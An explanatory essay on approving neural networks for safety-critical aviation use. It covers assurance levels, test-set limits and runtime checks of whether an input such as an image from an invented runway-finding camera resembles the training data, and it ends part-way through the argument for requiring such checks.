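# Using neural networks in safety-critical systems: why it matters whether a decision is supported by similar training data

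## How safety-critical systems are approved, and what a neural network changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a machine that delivers radiation to a patient. Before such a system enters service, a regulator or another independent body usually has to agree, based on evidence from the developer, that it is safe enough. Neural networks fit badly into that process because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. A network answers every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the answer may not show that the input was unfamiliar. One argument is therefore that nobody should approve a network for a safety-critical job unless it comes with a similarity check, which indicates, while the system is running, whether the current input resembles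 the training data.

The argument is easier to understand with some background on how systems are ordinarily approved, for which civil aviation has detailed public rules. The example used throughout is an invented system that has a camera in the nose of an airliner and software that must find the runway during landing and report the position of its corners, so that the pilots or the autopilot can line up with it.

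### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for makers of large airplanes, describes one of the acceptable ways to show that onboard systems comply. The document's history of the rules defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure when needed would be catastrophic.

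The manufacturer begins by listing failure conditions, which are the ways a function could stop or go wrong, and the effect of each on the aircraft and the people in it. If the runway camera goes blank on a clear day while both pilots are looking out of the window, the effect may be minor. If it instead places the runway fifty metres to the left of the real one, in fog, and the autopilot follows, the effect may be catastrophic. The severity depends on what the rest of the aircraft does with the camera's output. It also matters that pilots would easily notice a blank screen but not a misplaced runway. The FAA calls a failure latent if nobody detects it when it occurs, and manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical.

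The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and allows more severe failures a lower probability. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, has a matching scale of assurance levels from A to E. Assurance means justified confidence that a product will do its job, and the level determines how much work the developer must do to establish that confidence. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, lists the number of objectives the standard sets at each level.

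| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too burdened to be reliable | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
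| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours, so the expected number of occurrences over the fleet's lifetime is 0.09. The FAA describes such a failure as one that nobody anticipates in the life of all airplanes of the type. In addition, no single failure is allowed to lead to catastrophe. The FAA uses these figures to supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them is not enough on its own to establish compliance.

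Figures of this kind suit parts that wear out, but software does not wear out. Its errors are present from the start and appear when a particular input triggers them. For a simple system, the FAA notes, exhaustive testing may still find the errors. For a complex one, developers either cannot determine all the system's possible states or would have too many tests to run. They rely instead on development assurance, which is disciplined, documented work on requirements, design and checking. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. The levels therefore indicate how rigorously people tried to keep mistakes out of a program, not how often it fails.

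### From requirement to code

A safety case is the usual way to explain why all this work should convince anyone that a system is safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, quote a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The operating environment matters because evidence that a landing aid is safe at large airports in daylight does not show that it is safe at a gravel strip at dusk. A safety case has a conclusion, premises that support it, evidence for those premises, and stated assumptions. It should also explain why the premises are enough to support the conclusion.

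DO-178C lists objectives but doesn't contain such an argument. Holloway and Graydon, working at NASA for the FAA, reconstructed the one it implies. At level D, the main argument is that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine the wider system's requirements for it, and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Level C adds a layer between the high-level requirements and the finished program, made up of low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from and source code that complies with them. Levels B and A add stricter testing and more checks by independent people.

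For a conventional program the chain is easy to follow. Suppose the aircraft must warn its crew when it drifts too far to one side on final approach. A high-level requirement might be that below 500 feet the software shall raise an alert if the sideways deviation exceeds a set limit for more than one second. Low-level requirements then specify the comparison, the timer and the alert signal. A programmer writes perhaps twenty lines of code, and testers write cases with deviations just under and just over the limit, and with durations of 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. Trace records link every requirement to its code and tests, so a reviewer can find the code for any requirement and the requirement behind any line.

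Testers also measure coverage by recording which parts of the program their tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests derived from the requirements don't execute some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

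The chain gives a reviewer a piece-by-piece account of why the program does what it does, in terms that other engineers can dispute. It doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe, since a program can follow a bad requirement perfectly. Holloway and Graydon found that the implied argument depends heavily on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements, and that DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient.

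### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its nodes stand in layers. Each node takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function:

output = activation(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the runway camera's network, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last gives the positions of the runway's four corners in the picture. The number of weights grows quickly. Connecting every pixel of a small grey image, 100 by 100, to each of 100 nodes takes a million weights.

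Nobody chooses these weights by hand. Engineers collect images from many approaches and mark the true corners in each; the marks are the labels. They then divide the collection into three sets, whose uses Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, lay out for NASA. The training set comes first. A learning algorithm runs the network, at the start with arbitrary weights, on the training images and measures how wrong it is with a loss function, for instance the mean squared error

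L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer for image i and yᵢ is the label. The algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times.

With the validation set, engineers compare versions of the network and tune it, for example by changing the number of layers or the length of training. The test set stays locked away until the end. Its only use is to measure how well the finished network performs on images that played no part in making it. After that the weights stay fixed. Software engineers convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, and check that its performance has survived the conversion. (Some networks go on learning in service, but Agogino and colleagues deal with fixed ones.)

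### Where the trace breaks off

The program that runs a neural network is short and ordinary. For each layer, it multiplies, adds and applies the activation function. A reviewer can trace this code to a requirement to evaluate the network correctly, and can test it in the usual way. But the same code with different weights would detect cats instead of runways. The ability to detect runways comes from the million or more weights that training produced, and no line of code or individual weight corresponds to a particular requirement for runway detection. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, also argues that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link between requirement and implementation.

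The difficulty starts one step earlier, with the requirements. "Warn of sideways drift" can be broken down into comparisons and timers, but "find the runway" cannot, because nobody can write out which patterns of pixels amount to a runway in rain. That is much of the reason for using a network. Agogino and colleagues identify perception as a kind of function for which the usual tracing is not readily available, and they describe the data as encoding the lower-level requirements. The labelled images replace the detailed specification, and a reviewer can inspect them one at a time but cannot tell from reading them what they require as a set.

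Coverage measurement fails as well. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) showed that the result depends on the activation function. With a smooth function, the code has no branches and a single test satisfies MC/DC. A common alternative, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero, so every node is an if-then-else branch. The number of on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and a hundred nodes have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching each node on and off once would take far fewer tests, but it would show little, because the network's output depends on which nodes are on together.

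Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether data can stand in for a specification. They trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway, after checking that the data contained no example of a swerve to the left with another vehicle there. They then computed the largest leftward speed each network could suggest in that situation. For the five networks where the computation finished, this maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second. Not all of the networks met the safety property, so the absence of dangerous examples from the data was not enough to determine what the networks would do. Mathematical proof offers a partial remedy, since it can replace tracing for some properties. However, the method could not find the maximum for the largest network, and it requires a danger that someone can state in terms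 of the inputs. That was possible here because the predictor's 84 inputs included a number for "a vehicle on the left", but a camera image has no such number for "a runway".

Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews whether existing standards suit machine learning. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe how machine learning differs from conventional engineering. Conventional engineers start from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, and design software for other people to understand, with source code that traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine develops the low-level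 design from data. People cannot directly understand the result, and the low-level design does not trace directly to the function's purpose.

Despite the gap, some networks still have a path to approval for use in aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company and the FAA agreed on a way to show that it complies at level D. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the argument at level D goes from requirements to the finished program without relying on low-level requirements or source code, so the missing links matter least there. A runway finder that an autopilot follows in fog would fall under a much stricter level. The committee's new standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C in the version presented in 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft due on 31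 December 2026.

### What a test set can support

Without that trace, approval depends much more on testing. Testing has to establish generalisation, which Agogino and colleagues define as the capacity to perform as required on inputs that did not occur during development but belong to the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the stated range of conditions for which engineers design the network, such as daylight, visibility above some minimum and paved runways of certain widths. Engineers want to know the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on the inputs the network will receive in use. Nobody can measure performance in use directly before the aircraft flies, so engineers estimate it from the test set.

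The substitution assumes that the images are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each test image is a separate draw from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training images. For the result to apply in service, the images seen in real operation must also come from that source in those proportions. If 10,000 test images meet these conditions and the network gets every one right, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate in use is below about 3 in 10,000. Converting this rate per image into a probability per flight hour takes further assumptions, for instance about whether one bad frame follows another. Agogino and colleagues accept that such performance measures do not readily relate to safety objectives.

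Test data can easily lose its independence from the training data. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the test partly measures memory. The other half of the assumption, that the test data resemble the conditions the network will meet in use, is harder to check. Suppose engineers filmed approaches to ten airports between May and September and set aside a random tenth of the images for testing. The random split makes the test set resemble the training set, so a high score shows that the network handles images like those it was trained on, but neither set represents winter. An average score can also hide failures in rare conditions. If 50 of the 10,000 test images show snow and the network fails only on those 50, it still scores 99.5%, but it may be wrong on every approach on a snowy day at a northern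 airport.

Careful collection and a well-written ODD help. Agogino and colleagues suggest that engineers can also gather images in service and measure performance again, although the aircraft is already flying by then. They consider it infeasible to sample all possible inputs, and a written list of conditions can include only what its writers thought of. On a January evening at an eleventh airport, with snow over the painted markings, the network will still report four corners, just as quickly as it did in June. A reviewer could read a conventional program's code to find out what it does in such a case, but with the network the reviewer has a test score and must work out which inputs that score is evidence for.

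## What it can mean for an input to resemble the training data

A test score is evidence about inputs that resemble the training data. But "resemble" can mean that the conditions are ones the engineers planned for, that the image could have come from the same source as the training images, or that the network handles it as well as it handles those images. An image can resemble the training data in one of these senses but not another, as four invented images from the runway camera show. Suppose again that engineers filmed approaches to ten airports between May and September, and that they designed the network for clear daylight and for runways with visible markings and nothing in front of them.

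- The taxiway image shows a clear July afternoon. A wide taxiway lies beside the runway, as in many training images, and the network places the four corners on the taxiway.
- The snow image shows a bright January noon. Snow covers the fields, but ploughs have cleared the runway. No training image contains snow, and the network still finds the right corners.
- The solar image shows a clear June day with a long, dark solar farm next to the runway. No training image contains a solar farm, and the network places the corners around it.
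- The fog image shows grey haze and a few faint lights. The network reports four corners, all of them wrong.

### Planned conditions, familiar data and correct answers

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts a network's possible inputs into three overlapping sets, with runway detection as the example.

In their scheme, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of all images that meet the stated conditions. Their conditions are clear daylight without fog or rain, distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and 4 degrees to either side. An image that breaks any condition, such as the fog image, is an ODD violation. The other three images meet all the conditions.

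The in-distribution domain contains the images that come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same source with the same proportions. An image outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Dario and colleagues use "OOD threat" only for images that are outside this domain but inside the ODD, so that no image is counted both as an OOD threat and as outside the ODD. The snow and solar images are OOD threats, and the taxiway image is in-distribution.

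The model scope is the set of inputs that one particular trained network gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A second network trained on the same images has a different scope. For corner positions, exact equality is too strict, so engineers have to choose a tolerance. On a typical approach, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's computed position by hundreds of metres. A tighter tolerance shrinks the model scope even though the network and the images stay the same.

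| Image | Inside the ODD | In-distribution | Inside the model scope | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary July approach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal use |
| Taxiway | Yes | Yes | No | In-distribution error |
| Snow | Yes | No | Yes | Generalisation beyond the training distribution |
| Solar farm | Yes | No | No | OOD threat that causes a failure |
| Fog | No | No | No | ODD violation |

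Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution domain and the model scope as two overlapping regions inside the larger ODD, but both can extend beyond it. Training data can fall outside the ODD. For example, only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the collection they used showed the runway from a viewpoint inside the approach cone. A network can also give the right answer outside the ODD, but they leave such cases out because the network shouldn't receive those images. The model scope doesn't necessarily contain the whole training set either. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often include examples the finished classifier gets wrong, so a network can make an error even on an image it was trained on.

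A monitor also needs different information to check each set. To check the ODD, it needs a list of rules and often other sensors, such as satellite navigation for the aircraft's position. To check the in-distribution domain, it needs a comparison with the training data. To check the model scope directly, it would need the correct answer, which would make the network unnecessary. A monitor can therefore only look for signs of failure, for instance in the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues class every monitor that uses the network's internal values or outputs as a model-scope monitor, including many that their designers describe as OOD detectors. They do this because an odd internal value may come from an unusual image or from an error the network makes on an ordinary one.

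Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define out-of-distribution (OOD) differently in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data cover it poorly. A network may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as OOD, while Dario and colleagues would call the last an in-distribution error if the training data covered the sign well. When a supplier claims that a monitor detects OOD inputs, a reviewer needs to know which definition the supplier used.

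### What a list of conditions leaves out

Engineers usually describe an ODD by its parameters, such as altitude, distance and brightness, with a permitted range for each. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from such a list and classifies the data that a network may receive. The paper contributes to the aviation standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting together.

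Nominal data lie within the ranges set for the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), and outliers lie outside them. Edge cases have one parameter at its limit, and corner cases generally have several at their limits at once. The other two categories are harder to notice. An "inlier" is a value that an error has moved into the permitted range, as when a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. "Novelty" data satisfy every listed parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the list included one more parameter.

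In the paper's example, a network operates during take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. This list of conditions leaves out air temperature. In air warmer than any in the training data, an ordinary speed and altitude can still call for a different response. The solar image is novelty data for the runway finder because nobody listed what may stand beside a runway.

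Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data during operation, because engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. This argument is persuasive for a network that receives only speed and altitude, since a monitor can't detect an unusual temperature from those two numbers, but it is less persuasive for a camera. The solar farm is visible in the image, so a monitor that compares whole images might react to it even though nobody thought of solar farms. This possibility is a reason to check an input's similarity to the training data as well as the listed conditions.

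Each part of a system can also have its own ODD. In the take-off example, the engineers have too little training data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the network to altitudes of zero and above. The component around the network still has to handle lower airports, perhaps by other means. Similarly, the fog image could be outside the ODD of the runway network but inside that of the whole landing system, which might switch to radio guidance. Sometimes an outlier shows that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so either the designers never meant the network for them or they set the limit too low.

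Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the ODD from recorded data instead of from an expert's list. Each recorded set of conditions has its own affinity function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. For new conditions x, the method combines the affinities to all N records:

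α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Two records with an affinity of 0.5 each give a combined value of 0.75. If α(x) reaches a set threshold, x is inside the ODD. The resulting region can follow the shape of the data, which is an advantage over a convex boundary. If the records form a curved band, a convex boundary around them also includes the empty space within the curve, which may represent conditions that never occur or are unsafe.

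With this method, the ODD is close to an in-distribution domain, but for measured conditions rather than images. The snow image can be well inside the ODD if the records contain only the aircraft's position and attitude, but it can be outside if they also contain snow depth.

### Changed appearance and changed content

Snow, fog and camera noise change how a scene looks, while a solar farm adds something new to it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates these kinds of change by treating an image as the product of semantic features, which determine its label, and covariate features, which do not. A covariate shift changes the image's appearance, and a semantic shift changes its content. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) stresses that the two can vary independently, so one image may contain both shifts, such as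 a new object seen at night.

A covariate shift doesn't change the correct answer. The runway's corners are in the same place in fog as on a clear day, although they may be impossible to find. New content can leave the network with no correct answer to give. If a network can only answer "cat" or "dog", for example, both answers are wrong for a picture of an aeroplane, so every such picture is outside the model scope. The solar image is a milder case, because the runway's four corners are still there and the network could have found them. A network that always reports four corners would have no correct answer for a picture of a motorway with no runway in it.

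The task determines which features count as content. ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, includes "snow" as a label, although snow is only background in many other collections. Snow on the fields is appearance for the runway finder, but snow would be content for a network that detects slippery runways.

The distinction affects what a monitor can detect. Simple measurements of the whole image, such as its brightness or colour saturation, can reveal fog or noise. They would probably miss the solar farm, because an image containing it may have ordinary values for every such measurement. Detecting new content requires a method that can interpret the scene to some extent.

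The correct labels can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose the airline decides that "corner" should mean the corner of the part of the runway where aircraft may touch down, instead of the corner of the paved surface. At some airports, the network's answers would then be wrong even for images identical to those it trained on, and comparing images could not reveal the problem.

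### A distribution describes many images

A distribution gives the proportions of different images in a collection. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a set of new data "out-of-distribution" when its distribution differs from that of the training data. A single image can only be improbable under a distribution, and improbable images do occur. If one of the ten airports is far enough north, another season of filming there might have included a late snowfall in May. The snow image would then be a rare image from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also distinguish an outlier, which may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, from a real change of distribution.

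Any cut-off for single images therefore rejects some images that come from the training distribution. Engineers might set it to reject the most unusual 1% of such images. If the camera takes ten images a second during a three-minute approach, the monitor will then reject on average 18 of the 1,800 images, even if they all come from the training distribution. These rejections will tend to come in bursts because consecutive images are similar.

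Conversely, the distribution of images can change without any single image being unusual. Suppose 2% of the training images show narrow runways, and the network errs on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 0.3%. If the airline starts flying mainly to small airports, so that half of the images show narrow runways, the error rate rises to about 5%. Images of both kinds occurred in training, so a monitor that checks images one at a time may not detect the change. Such a change in the distribution over time, called drift, would show up only in a count over many flights.

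The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is unclear even when engineers create the change themselves. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in steps, and a network's classification accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The pictures did not clearly stop being in-distribution at any step, and the network still classified some of the brightest ones correctly. The researchers conclude that only the training data are indisputably in-distribution. They suggest a clearer definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. This definition would help an airline decide when to withdraw a network from service, but it can't determine whether a single image taken during a landing is OOD.

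### Likeness depends on how the input is described

Engineers who accept that they can only look for improbable images still have to measure improbability. A common method is to estimate the probability density of the training data and reject inputs where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that which inputs this method rejects depends on the variables used to describe them.

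A density is an amount of probability per unit of some variable. If an invertible formula replaces the variable x with z, each image keeps all its information but the scale stretches in some places and shrinks in others. The density changes to match:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|

Let x be the average brightness of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the training images have density p(x) = 2x, so bright images are more common than dark ones. Engineers could just as well record the square or the cube of x. To get the density of the new quantity, we divide p(x) by that quantity's derivative. The density of the square is 2x/(2x) = 1, which is the same for all images, and the density of the cube is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is higher for dark images.

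| Recorded variable | Density at a dark image (x = 0.2) | Density at a bright image (x = 0.8) | Which looks rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 1.60 | The dark image |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | The bright image |

The same two images and the same training data lead to opposite conclusions. This matters in practice because many cameras store roughly the light intensity raised to a power, rather than the intensity itself.

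Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, some invertible change of variables can give the points almost any ranking by density. This holds even when the density is known perfectly, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. They also built a picture from mostly black pixels of slightly different shades, with a few white pixels and very few of one particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels are, which lowers their density to about 10⁻³, roughly the same as that of the white pixels. The dark grey has a density of 10⁻⁴, so a density test rejects only the grey pixels, although most people would pick out the white ones as odd.

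Density tests may still work despite this result, since engineers rarely choose their variables to fool a test, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. But a developer has to justify the choice of variables, because the data cannot determine it. One remedy is to divide the density of the training data by the density of a second, "background" distribution. A change of variable multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the background distribution is a guess about what abnormal inputs look like, and the monitor is meant to catch inputs that nobody foresaw. The method of Christensen and colleagues rescales each parameter, so its result is the same in feet as in metres, but replacing a distance with its cube could still change which records are close.

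The measured distance between images also depends on which parts are compared. If a monitor compares the snow image with the training images pixel by pixel, the difference is large because snow-covered fields fill most of the picture. If it compares only the runway and its markings, the difference is small. The solar farm might change only a few per cent of the pixels. A pixel-by-pixel comparison could therefore reject the snow image, which the network gets right, and accept the solar farm image, which the network gets wrong.

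Many monitors compare inputs by the features the network has learned to compute, rather than by raw pixels. These features suit the network's task, but they may omit what makes an input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance between features could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily.

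### Confidence and the kinds of uncertainty

Many networks report a confidence score with each answer. In a classifier, the score usually compares the available answers with one another, so a high score doesn't show that the input is familiar. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cars and trucks that is given a picture of a dog. If the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may answer "truck" with high confidence. Similarly, a runway finder might report high confidence for the solar farm, which is long, dark and straight-edged, and lower confidence for a familiar scene in which the far end of the runway is only a few pixels wide.

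Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data should reduce it. Much of the uncertainty in the fog image is aleatory, because the picture doesn't contain enough information to locate the corners. The uncertainty about the solar image is epistemic, since a few hundred labelled pictures of solar farms would probably remove it.

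The division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the engineers treat as fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is random to an ordinary observer but more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. More training images from the same camera won't reduce the aleatory uncertainty, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring something additional can. For instance, an infrared camera might show the runway through some kinds of fog.

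A popular method estimates the two parts by comparing several versions of a network. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a definite answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two answers:

epistemic part = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the individual answers

Suppose each version estimates the probability that a dark strip is a runway. If every version gives 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. If half give 100% and half give 0%, the average answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the individual answers have an entropy of 0, and the epistemic part is 1 bit. If all of them give a 100% probability that the solar farm is a runway, every term is 0. This can easily happen because all the versions were trained on the same images.

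*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that this difference only estimates the uncertainty that unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate. The paper also describes as misleading the common belief that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data while aleatory uncertainty does not. Epistemic uncertainty does sometimes rise with distance. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows an example in which a model is fitted to part of a wave-shaped curve and its stated uncertainty grows outside that part, where its predictions are wrong. But when he trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, some of the clothing produced low uncertainty and some of the digits produced high uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate may help predict errors,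 but it does not measure whether an input is familiar.

### Whether the features the network relies on are present

Valentin and colleagues propose a different criterion, which is whether the network has found in the image the things it normally uses to locate a runway. Their network divides each image into a grid of 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers, z. An algorithm then expresses each list approximately as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns:

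z = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

There are 512 patterns d, and at most eight of the weights x are non-zero for any patch. Each pattern may correspond to a feature that people can recognise, such as the edge of the tarmac or a threshold marking.

The researchers used runway images from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery to separate useful features from incidental ones. They ranked the features by how much their activity varied between sources and split the list in the middle, calling the less variable half content features and the rest style features. A feature that is active in 4%, 4%, 5% and 5% of the patches from the four sources is a content feature, and probably relates to something they share, such as the shape of runways. A feature that is active in 18% of the patches from one source and none from the others is a style feature, and probably reflects that source's colours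 or textures. The part of the network that calculates the corners had about 82% of its weight on content features.

An input then passes if the content features that the network relies on are present in the network's internal values. The researchers call an input that fails "out-of-model-scope", but Guérin and Dario each define model scope by whether the answer is correct. "Missing-feature input" is a clearer name. The researchers' proposed monitor treats the features as missing by default, and each active feature on its list can only count towards accepting the image.

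The fog image would probably fail this check, since fog hides edges and markings. The snow image would probably pass, as it should, because the ploughed runway has all its usual features. In this respect, the check is closer to the network's task than a comparison of whole images. The taxiway image would probably also pass, because a taxiway has tarmac and straight edges and the real runway is also in view, but the network's answer is wrong. The solar image might pass or fail. Finding the features may therefore be necessary for a trustworthy answer, but it is not sufficient.

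The criterion is also limited by the data. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four sources show only clear skies, a feature that responds to clear sky will be equally active in all of them and will count as content. The monitor might then treat blue sky as evidence of a runway.

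## The argument for requiring a similarity check, premise by premise

The argument for a similarity check has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval requires justified confidence about how often, and how badly, the network will fail in operation.
2. For a neural network, that confidence rests mainly on test results, which are evidence only about inputs like those in the tests.
3. In operation, the network will also receive unfamiliar inputs.
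4. The network's output does not reliably show when this happens.
5. Therefore something else must show it, or engineers must exclude unfamiliar inputs in another way.

An "unfamiliar" input here is one that is out-of-distribution (OOD) by the engineers' chosen measure of similarity. Because data is usually split at random into training and test sets, an image that resembles the test set generally resembles the training set too. A similarity check is one way to meet the requirement in the conclusion, though the conclusion doesn't mention it. The argument makes the check compulsory only where the other ways fail.

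### How a few unfamiliar images change the failure rate

Let q be the share of inputs in operation that are unfamiliar, e_in the network's error rate on familiar inputs, and e_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Then

failure rate = (1 − q)·e_in + q·e_out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the runway finder errs on 0.1% of its test images. In service, 1% of the images are unfamiliar, and it errs on 30% of those. Its failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.4%, four times the test rate. Three quarters of the errors come from the unfamiliar 1% of images. The table gives the failure rate for other values, with e_in still at 0.1%.

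| Share of unfamiliar images (q) | e_out = 0.1% | e_out = 30% | e_out = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 10.1% |

The test set measures only e_in. It contains no unfamiliar images, so it provides no estimate of e_out. It doesn't measure q either, because q depends on where and when the airline flies. Engineers who know nothing about e_out have to allow for any value from 0 to 1. Even to estimate q, they need some way to recognise unfamiliar images, if only in recordings they study after the flight.

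*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general version of this formula to predict a network's performance in new conditions. The method divides the possible situations into regions, measures the network's failure rate in each, and weights each rate by how often the region will occur in operation. For example, engineers who have tested a car's vision system in Palo Alto can use weather records to work out how much more weight to give the rainy tests when predicting its performance in Seattle. The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Three numbers described each situation: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. With 100,000 tests spread over 1,000 regions, the researchers could accurately predict how often the robot would succeed,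 fail harmlessly or collide under different mixes of situations.

Test results can therefore support claims about a mix of inputs different from the test set's, which usefully corrects premise 2. But the method requires at least one test in every region, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, which come from regions with no tests. It also assumes that the listed variables determine the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this isn't true of images, because many different sets of pixels can match the same values of those variables, and they leave that case to future work.

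### Whether approval needs a failure rate

Regulators approve ordinary software based on disciplined development, without a measured failure rate. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, acknowledges this in its guidance on machine learning. A developer could reasonably object that, under premise 1, networks must meet a standard that no other software has to meet.

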